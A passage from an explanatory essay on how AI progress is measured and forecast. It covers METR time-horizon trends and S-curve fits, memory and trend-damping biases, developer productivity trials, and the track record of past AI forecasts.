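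Epoch AI partly avoided the problem when it compared eight curves. One was a line with a break date chosen by BIC. But the winning option used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, so it needed no break date. Epoch already knew in 2026 that reasoning models had done well, though, so it did not choose this split entirely before seeing the evidence.

The researchers also checked whether any one model had decided the result. They removed each data point in turn, or each tenth of the data in the daily series, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves passed, so the exact form of the speed-up remains open. Because the time series are so short, even a perfect test would only compare one period of a few years with another, and could not show that the present is unusual in the history of AI as a whole.

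### Growth as a series of S-curves

In the February preprint *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data fit a curve that levels off about as well as they fit continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had earlier tried such a curve and placed its inflection point, where growth is fastest in absolute terms and begins to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

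An S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential early enough to be useful. Its early part is almost exponential, and even at the inflection point it has reached half the value that the initial exponential would have. That gap is the same size as METR's usual margin of error for a single model, a factor of two. So an S-curve may be past its inflection point before anyone can be confident that growth is slowing, and a few noisy results can suggest an inflection that isn't there.

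Their measure of fit also favours the S-curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues compared errors in minutes, so a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-4, whose horizon was about five minutes on the tasks then in use, as for a model with a horizon of nearly three hours. The newest models therefore largely determine which curve fits better. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the S-curve also has one more adjustable value, and they tested both curves on the data used to fit them.

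New models soon put the single S-curve in doubt. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. On the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August, so a curve with its inflection in June should level off at about three to four and a half hours. Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, was slightly above that range, but by much less than its margin of error. A few months later, Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. That result came from the revised tasks, but the revision had changed recent horizons far too little to explain the gap.

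The paper's other model is more interesting, because it allows for one technology taking over from another. In it, the time horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

For models that do not reason before they answer, the reasoning term is zero. The researchers estimate that the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and that the reasoning curve will pass its own in June 2026. In between, the gains from reasoning kept total growth close to exponential. On this view, smooth exponential growth comes from a series of separate inventions whose gains each level off, and it ends if no new invention arrives in time.

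Ge and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. On a logarithmic chart, each curve adds to the slope until its inflection point and then adds almost nothing, so with k curves the slope falls in stages from k to zero. This simplified product can only slow down on such a chart, but the measurements for 2024 show a speed-up. The two-curve formula can produce a speed-up because reasoning contributes little at first and then multiplies everything else.

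Epoch's comparison, published two months later, is a partial test. Accelerating curves predicted new time horizons better than a constant exponential did, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown already under way. But none of the eight curves Epoch compared could level off, so the comparison didn't test an S-curve. The predicted inflection in June 2026 is even harder to check with time horizons, because METR's tasks can no longer measure the strongest models. Epoch's capabilities index kept rising at its usual rate until September, which is slight evidence against a slowdown, though it covers only three months after the predicted inflection.

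Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and were not trying to make their own forecast. Their single S-curve has held up poorly, but their more general warning still applies. A trend that depended on new methods in the past will probably need more of them, and past data can't show whether those methods will be found.

### Stating a jump so that others can check it

The claim that "AI made a huge leap in late 2025" can't be checked because it doesn't name a metric, a scale, a baseline period or the uncertainty. A testable claim would be that METR's 50% time horizon advanced between August and November 2025 by the equivalent of 0.28 years of progress, measured against an exponential baseline from March 2023 to February 2025, and that the error in the two measurements is larger than the step. Stating these choices lets readers change them. The step becomes 3.7 years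 with a linear scale, and 0.62 years with the older set of tasks.

An analyst who claims a trend break should also explain how they chose the break date and how the result changes if that date moves by a few months. The best evidence comes from models released after the claim is published, because the analyst can't have fitted the trend line to their scores. If Anthropic's pace really has doubled, its next few models should score well above the old trend even when the calculation starts after Mythos and so excludes the jump itself.

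## How memory and intuition misjudge the pace of change

People judge the pace of change partly from memory, which tends to make the present look unusually fast, and partly from intuition about how a trend will continue, which makes continued growth look slower than it is. People who use AI at work also misjudge how much faster it makes them.

### Milestones that crowd toward the present

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that history is speeding up. He plotted major turning points from fifteen lists, ranging from the origin of life to the computer, by how long ago each event happened and the time until the next one. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line, so the gaps between events kept shrinking toward the present. Kurzweil expected this acceleration to lead to a "singularity" around 2045, a period of change too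 fast for unaided humans to follow.

In 2006 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, presented a similar pattern and then gave a reason to distrust it. He counted backwards from 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years and found major developments at intervals that halve each time. His list starts 512 lifetimes before 2040, when modern humans began to spread from Africa. These are some of the later entries:

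| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Developments |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing, the first high civilisations |
| 32 | 500 BC | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
| 16 | AD 800 | Book printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Guns, the Renaissance, printing in Europe |
| 4 | 1720 | The Enlightenment, early steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft |
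| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, the World Wide Web |

Schmidhuber allowed an error of about 10% in each interval, which for writing means 500 years either way. He also admitted that he might notice the patterns that suited him and ignore others, because he was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence himself. He added that Kurzweil's historians were all contemporary and presumably had a similar bias.

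He imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on printing in Europe (around 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. If each gap is half the last, all the gaps add up to 96 years, and history should converge in 1540.

Schmidhuber suggested that such lists may reflect how individuals and societies remember the past. Both might give equal space in memory to periods that double in length as they go back, so that events from two to four lifetimes ago get about as much room as events from four to eight lifetimes ago.

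A simple calculation shows that this is enough to produce the pattern. Suppose important events happen at a steady rate of r per year, and the chance that people still regard an event as a milestone t years later is c/t. The number of remembered milestones between t and 2t years ago is then

∫ (r × c / u) du, from u = t to u = 2t, which equals r × c × ln 2.

The result does not depend on t, so every doubling of the distance into the past contains the same number of milestones. If that number is one, a historian in 2026 might list events from 1706, 1866, 1946, 1986, 2006 and 2016, with gaps of 160, 80, 40, 20 and 10 years. A historian in 1526 would list 1206, 1366, 1446, 1486, 1506 and 1516, with the same gaps. On Kurzweil's chart, an event t years ago is followed by a gap of t/2 years, so the points form a straight line. Both historians would conclude that change was speeding up as it approached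 their own time, although events had happened at the same rate throughout.

### Whether the great milestones survive

The forecaster Theodore Modis made a similar argument in a 2012 book chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list of milestones because it was as important as the internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people in a thousand years would have heard of Facebook or the internet.

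In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) now thinks forgetting explains only part of the pattern. He uses just fourteen milestones from the past 700,000 years, from the domestication of fire to AI in 2023, and argues that people will not forget events this important. His forecasts also depend mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onward, and he considers that period too short for people to have forgotten anything comparable.

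This is a good answer to the worry about forgetting, since historians are unlikely to have overlooked an invention as important as the printing press. But a milestone list also needs a ranking, and it is hard to know after only two years whether AI belongs in the same class as fire. Modis believes that people recognised the importance of the internet and AI immediately, but Schmidhuber (2007) remarks in *2006*, a survey of AI's history, that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance.

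Modis's method may also contribute to the pattern. He collected 128 events from a Nobel laureate in biochemistry, a few other scientists, his own earlier work with a colleague, ChatGPT and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". He then sorted them into time bins that grow geometrically wider into the past and treated each cluster as one milestone. The wide bins merge ancient events thousands of years apart, while the narrow bins separate recent events only decades apart, so the gaps between milestones should shrink somewhat toward the present.

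His conclusion is also very different from Kurzweil's. He assumes that the growth of complexity follows a bell-shaped curve, so he predicts that the next comparable milestone will arrive only around 2050 and that later gaps will lengthen. If similar lists of milestones can support both an explosion and a slowdown, the forecast must depend largely on the choice of curve.

Lists that people compiled long ago would provide a better test. If history really is converging on 2040, as on Schmidhuber's scale, the latest milestones on a list from 1900 should date from around 1720 and 1880, 160 years apart, because the rapid part was still to come. If memory produces the pattern, the milestones should instead crowd toward 1900, with gaps of only a few years at the end. Researchers could check this with old chronologies and world histories, as long as they applied the same rule for choosing events to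 each. Kurzweil's and Modis's lists can't settle the question because they all come from recent decades. A mixed result is also possible, because the world has far more scientists than in 1900 and may well produce important inventions more often.

The history of AI offers a small example of how lists of milestones change over time. In 1985, a researcher might have named the Logic Theorist (1956), ELIZA (1966), SHRDLU (1971), Japan's Fifth Generation project (1981) and the American response to it (1983). Chronologies written today usually reduce the early 1980s to a line about expert systems and cluster around 2012, 2017, 2020 and 2022. It would be easy to choose other events and get different gaps, but a crowded recent chronology is clearly poor evidence that AI has sped up.

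### Underestimating steady growth

People usually underestimate how much a growing quantity will increase. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked for its value five years later. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 each year, so the correct answer is about 22,000. Around two thirds of the participants answered with less than a tenth of that. Adding the last yearly increase of 93 five more times would give 613.

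Everyday experience with growing quantities did not reduce the error. In a 1978 experiment, Wagenaar and Han Timmers found that showing people more data points didn't help either. So people who follow every new AI model won't necessarily have a better sense of the trend than people who look once a year.

Psychologists and economists call this tendency exponential growth bias. It also affects decisions about money. A deposit of $1,000 at 7% annual interest grows to about $7,600 in 30 years, but would reach only $3,100 if the interest did not itself earn interest. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, studied American survey data in which people imagined buying $1,000 of furniture in twelve monthly instalments, then estimated the total they would repay and the interest rate this implied. A total of $1,200 looks like 20% interest, but the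 true annual rate is about 35% because the buyer pays back the loan throughout the year. Nearly everyone underestimated the rate implied by their own total. Households with larger errors also borrowed more and saved less, even after the economists accounted for many other differences between them.

People flatten ordinary trends too. In *Trend Damping* (2013), Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers had people look at a series of values on a graph and predict the next ones. The predictions were too low for steep upward trends and too high for steep downward ones. Participants may have started from the last value and not moved far enough away from it, but that alone can't explain why they exaggerated weak trends. Harvey and Reimers think people have adapted to an environment in which steep trends usually weaken.

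If so, the habit of flattening trends is often sensible. Wagenaar and Sagaria's index followed a fixed rule, so there was a correct answer, but real trends often end, as the growth in iPod storage did in Brooks's example. Flattening the trend in AI is a mistake only if growth continues. The experiments show that people who expect a slowdown may be following a habit rather than evidence about AI, but they don't rule one out.

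### Misreading logarithmic charts

Many readers misunderstand logarithmic charts, even though these charts turn steady doubling into a straight line that is easy to extend. *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, by Alessandro Romano and colleagues (2020), reports a study of about 2,000 Americans during the first wave of the pandemic. Asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of those shown a linear chart of COVID-19 deaths answered correctly, compared with 41% of those shown a logarithmic chart of the same data.

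The linear chart had an advantage because the question concerned amounts rather than growth rates, but the same confusion could easily affect charts of AI progress. If a model's time horizon doubles from one hour to two and later from eight hours to sixteen, the line on a logarithmic chart rises by the same height both times. A reader who takes height for amount will think the second step also added one hour, when it added eight.

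Scientific training doesn't prevent people from misreading logarithmic graphs. Duncan Menge and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America for *Logarithmic Scales in Ecological Data Presentation May Cause Misinterpretation*. By their overall measure, 93% interpreted graphs with linear axes correctly, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic. Charts like METR's are easier to read because they have ordinary dates along the bottom, so these figures may overstate their difficulty.

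### Surprised by the past, cautious about the future

A person can be astonished by how much AI has changed and still expect too little from continued growth. Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour and doubles every four months. Each year, an observer looks at the increase over the last four months and expects three more increases of the same size in the coming year.

| Year | Observer's forecast from the year before | Actual horizon |
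|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 hour |
| 1 | 2.5 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 | 20 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 | 160 hours | 512 hours |

Each year, the actual value is 3.2 times what the observer forecast. The doubling time never changes, but the observer experiences each year as a sudden jump and then makes another forecast that is too low by the same factor. Memory strengthens this impression because the remembered recent past is full of events that still seem important.

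A possible example comes from a survey METR (2026) conducted between February and April 2026, which asked 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents thus reported a 54% rise over the past year but expected only 25% over the next. Their prediction may prove right, and the 2025 figure comes from memory, but we would expect this pattern from people who perceive a recent jump and underestimate future growth.

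### METR's trial with experienced developers

In the best-known experiment on how AI affects people's own work, participants misjudged even whether it helped or hindered them, although such estimates should be more reliable than people's views of history. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025; abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), METR studied 16 programmers who had moderate experience with AI and had worked on their large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and most participants used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

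Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains the procedure. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large projects into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for that task. The developers recorded their screens while they worked, reported their time, and estimated how much time AI had saved. Because the developers made their forecasts before they knew which tasks would allow AI, METR could use those forecasts to adjust for differences in difficulty.

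The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

The confidence interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the slowdown might have been tiny. But the developers' estimate of 80 minutes is well below that range. The evidence that they misjudged their speed is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down by much.

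The trial could not be blind, because the developers knew whether they were using AI. METR examined 20 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, such as project size and quality standards, and concluded that the experimental design was unlikely to be the main cause. The developers' choice of tasks remains a weakness. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, as well as large open-ended tasks that might have benefited more from it. The result also comes from developers who already knew their code very well and used models from early 2025.

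### What happened when METR repeated the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The trial still produced data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first one. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

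| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals are consistent with no effect. METR still thinks AI probably did speed these developers up, and by more than the table suggests. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restrictions. Some worked on something else while an AI agent was running,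 which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

However, leaving out tasks with large expected gains biases the result only if the expectations are right, and the first trial had given good reason to doubt them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested those expectations using the tasks that developers did submit. AI sped up work by 6% across the whole sample and by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted substantial savings. The predictions were therefore somewhat informative, but the measured gain was still modest. The estimated speedup for the developer who seemed to benefit most was 25%.

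METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone did the same task, so nobody could hold back the work that suited AI best. But the figure compares two models on one task, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

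### Twelve times as productive

The largest self-reported gains come from Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that staff who used the company's best internal model in October 2026 rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

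These numbers would differ even if every answer were accurate. The staff compared their current work with the same work done without AI. METR compared the whole company's progress since October 2025 with its earlier progress, which had also benefited from AI. If AI had already made the company 1.3 times as fast in the earlier period, for example, doubling that pace would make it 2.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. The staff also rated the newest model, while METR's estimate covers a year in which the staff mostly used weaker models.

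Individual gains also shrink when only part of the work gets faster. If AI speeds up a share f of the necessary work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster, the total speed-up is about 2 times. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the total speed-up would be 2.2 times. The remaining 45% might consist of waiting for experiments to run, making decisions or competing for chips. This is one possible way to reconcile the two numbers, not a measurement of how Anthropic's staff spend their time.

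People may also count time saved on work they would not otherwise have done. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand, and truthfully report saving a week, even if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

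There are also good reasons to doubt the twelvefold figure. According to Infobae, METR gave it little weight partly because staff had put little effort into answering informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. In METR's own survey, seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions about value. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they are better calibrated or have become too sceptical.

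It is also unclear what a number like 12 means. After Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a strict definition. AI would have to help the company as much as if every technical employee, working without AI, did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The paper considered this very unlikely for Mythos, and a twelvefold gain by the same definition would be far harder to achieve.

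Records of output don't depend on memory, but they still need interpretation. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) stresses that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. He calculates that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the gain is smaller.

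## What the record of AI forecasts shows

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress, but mostly on different questions. They have tended to underestimate benchmark scores, which is consistent with experiments suggesting that people expect too little from a trend that continues. In the early decades of AI, many people, famously including the field's founders, expected machines with general human-level ability much too soon. It is too early to judge most of the dates that people give today. On social and economic effects, forecasters have expected both too much and too little.

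### The famous early predictions

Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. He read or skimmed several histories of the field, then looked up the original text of many predictions to see what the forecasters had meant. He concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate even the hype of those years.

Some pioneers were very optimistic. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would cause an explosive development in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was about sixteen years later than his earlier guess.

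Other famous predictions are less reliable as evidence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The article also misspelled the name of its subject, the robot Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". It claimed that Shakey could travel around the moon for months without guidance, although according to one history the robot could barely manage a straight corridor. Simon's 1960 prediction was also milder than it sounds, because he expected people to keep an advantage over machines in many jobs.

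The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. About 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. No such computer existed by 1992, and few people would say one existed by 2022, so well over half of the respondents were too optimistic. Most still expected a longer wait than the famous predictions suggested. Researchers may have been more hopeful ten years earlier, before machine translation lost its American funding, but Muehlhauser knows of no survey before 1972, and of no later one until 2005.

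The predictions people still quote are a poor sample of early opinion, partly because a promise with a date is more memorable than an uncertain remark. Most early AI papers don't mention how soon human-level machines might arrive, and sceptics perhaps had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, who had co-signed the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer that would be very difficult to invent. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected a period in which people and computers would think in partnership, and wrote that it might last ten years or 500.

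Forecasts that are too early are also proved wrong sooner than forecasts that are too late. A prediction of human-level AI by 1978 failed in 1978, but nobody can show that a prediction for 2300 was too pessimistic until human-level AI exists. Until then, every predicted date that has failed will have been too early, even if forecasters as a group had no bias.

Systematic collections have similar problems. Contractors working with MIRI, an AI safety institute, gathered most of the published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined. About 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. One of the futurists co-founded MIRI. People with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts. The collection also has only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, too few to show how opinion changed after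 the first boom.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmark forecasts are easier to judge because they specify a test, a date and a number. *AI forecasting two years in*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (2023), reviews a contest that he had started in 2021. Through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, he commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. These were the results for June 2022:

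| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising video clips | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first two results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% probability. When they made their predictions, the best MATH score was only 6.9%. The jump came from the language model Minerva, whose developers published its result on the day of the deadline. If Minerva's result had come out a day later, the forecast would have looked far better. The prizes were also small, about $20 per person for each question, but a better-paid team of experienced forecasters had given only about a one-in-four chance of a score that high by 2026.

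After this, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, and he had given a 41% probability to a lower one. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, and he had given a 66% probability to a lower one. Both results were therefore near the middle of his forecasts. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website that collects users' predictions, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5% in July 2022. So people could make good forecasts after the first surprise, though two results are a very small sample.

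With more questions, researchers can test for bias by checking where outcomes fall within the forecast ranges. If forecasters are unbiased, outcomes should land in the top tenth of their ranges about as often as in any other tenth. If too many land near the top, the forecasts were too low. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, applied this test to 69 resolved questions and found no evidence of bias overall.

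The total was balanced because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, but by so little that chance could explain it. Prieto doubts that some of these measures are very informative about AI. For example, one computing measure covers supercomputers that mostly run simulations, and the number of papers in a few months can depend on conference deadlines.

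The Forecasting Research Institute found larger errors in a tournament it held in 2022. The 169 participants included experts on each subject and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities the two groups gave to outcomes that later happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
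|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. In the same tournament, the median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be.

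Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

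The institute's regular panel of experts then underestimated progress again. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

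The forecast was clearly too low, but the test had only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five, and each further solution would add almost seven percentage points. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. By the reader's count, GPT-5.2 solved only two problems that no earlier model had solved.

In a later round of the panel, in April and May 2026, the median expert expected METR's best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is about 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months, which matches METR's original estimate of the doubling time. More recent estimates were around four months. Three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so models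 had nearly reached the forecast with more than seven months left in the year.

The same experts gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To get from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, the horizon would have to double only about once every three years. The experts answered two separate questions, so they may not have had one growth rate in mind, and they may have allowed for serious setbacks. But their answers resemble the trend damping that psychologists found in the laboratory. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, so they were less cautious than the experts on this question.

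### Dates for human-level AI

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI for 2050. But people who make such forecasts also predict nearer milestones, and researchers can check those predictions and whether the forecasters' answers are consistent with one another.

AI Impacts surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 about 32 milestones, including folding laundry and writing bestselling novels. In 2023, Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the researchers' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. The outcome fell outside their 90% range only once, when AI failed to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. The researchers correctly predicted that AI would be able to write a good essay for a high-school history class in 2023.

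AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 with mostly different researchers. When Alexander graded the answers in 2023, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and none had arrived later. No milestone could have been late by then, because the earliest median date for any of them was 2024, so the count isn't good evidence that researchers had suddenly become more pessimistic about AI progress.

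There is stronger evidence that the 2022 answers were poor. Eight of the nine milestones arrived sooner than the researchers' 90% ranges allowed. Several had happened before the survey. For example, a program beat leading poker players in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

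Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. If a moderately hard task always seems about six years away, people will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If AI then manages the task in 2023, the first forecast will look much better than the second, even though both came from the same reasoning. The median milestone date moved three years later between the surveys, half the six years it would have moved if respondents had always given the same number of years. Guessing this way would produce dates that are too late when progress is fast and too early when it is slow.

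The wording of a survey question can change a forecast more than years of new evidence. In the 2016 survey, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2061. The median date for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply was 2138, although AI Impacts considered the two questions nearly equivalent. In later surveys, the first date moved to 2047 and then to 2042. That total change of 19 years is about a quarter of the 77-year difference between the two wordings.

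Definitions and conditions also make headline dates hard to compare. In the 2026 panel, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a commercial system that could outperform a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 2050 as the date by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing, assuming that most panel members would agree before 2100 that it existed. The median probability for that assumption was 80%, and multiplying the two figures gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s if the probability rises evenly between the experts' dates.

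Readers can misunderstand a careful survey too. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the same panel on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported a 28% chance of a scenario with slow progress. A reader objected that the panel had estimated how likely the scenario was to match reality better than the other scenarios offered, not how likely it was to come true. The institute promised a correction.

The Metaculus medians have been less stable than the survey medians. The easier of the site's questions on general AI requires a system that can, among other things, pass a college entrance exam and play video games. The median date fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It dropped again around April 2022, when Google published a larger language model, but barely changed after ChatGPT's release. Between 2025 and 2026 the site's medians for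 general AI moved later, even though models were beating the forecasts for several benchmarks.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some recent forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people by the end of the year. In early 2026, members of the team graded the predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

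At 65% of the pace, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51, so the scenario would end in mid-2029. That is a large delay for anyone planning around the scenario, but still much earlier than most surveys suggest. The authors graded themselves, as Brooks does, and the grade covers only 2025, early in the scenario. It therefore hardly tests the most dramatic claims, which concern what happens once AI speeds up its own development. The grade also came before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic.

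*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public expected too little, experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Critics accused Todd's own March 2025 article of repeating industry hype, but he now thinks its numbers were too low.

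Forecasts of AI's effects on society, such as revenue and public attention, have erred less consistently in one direction. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises the results of an earlier survey about 2025. Respondents as a group were about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

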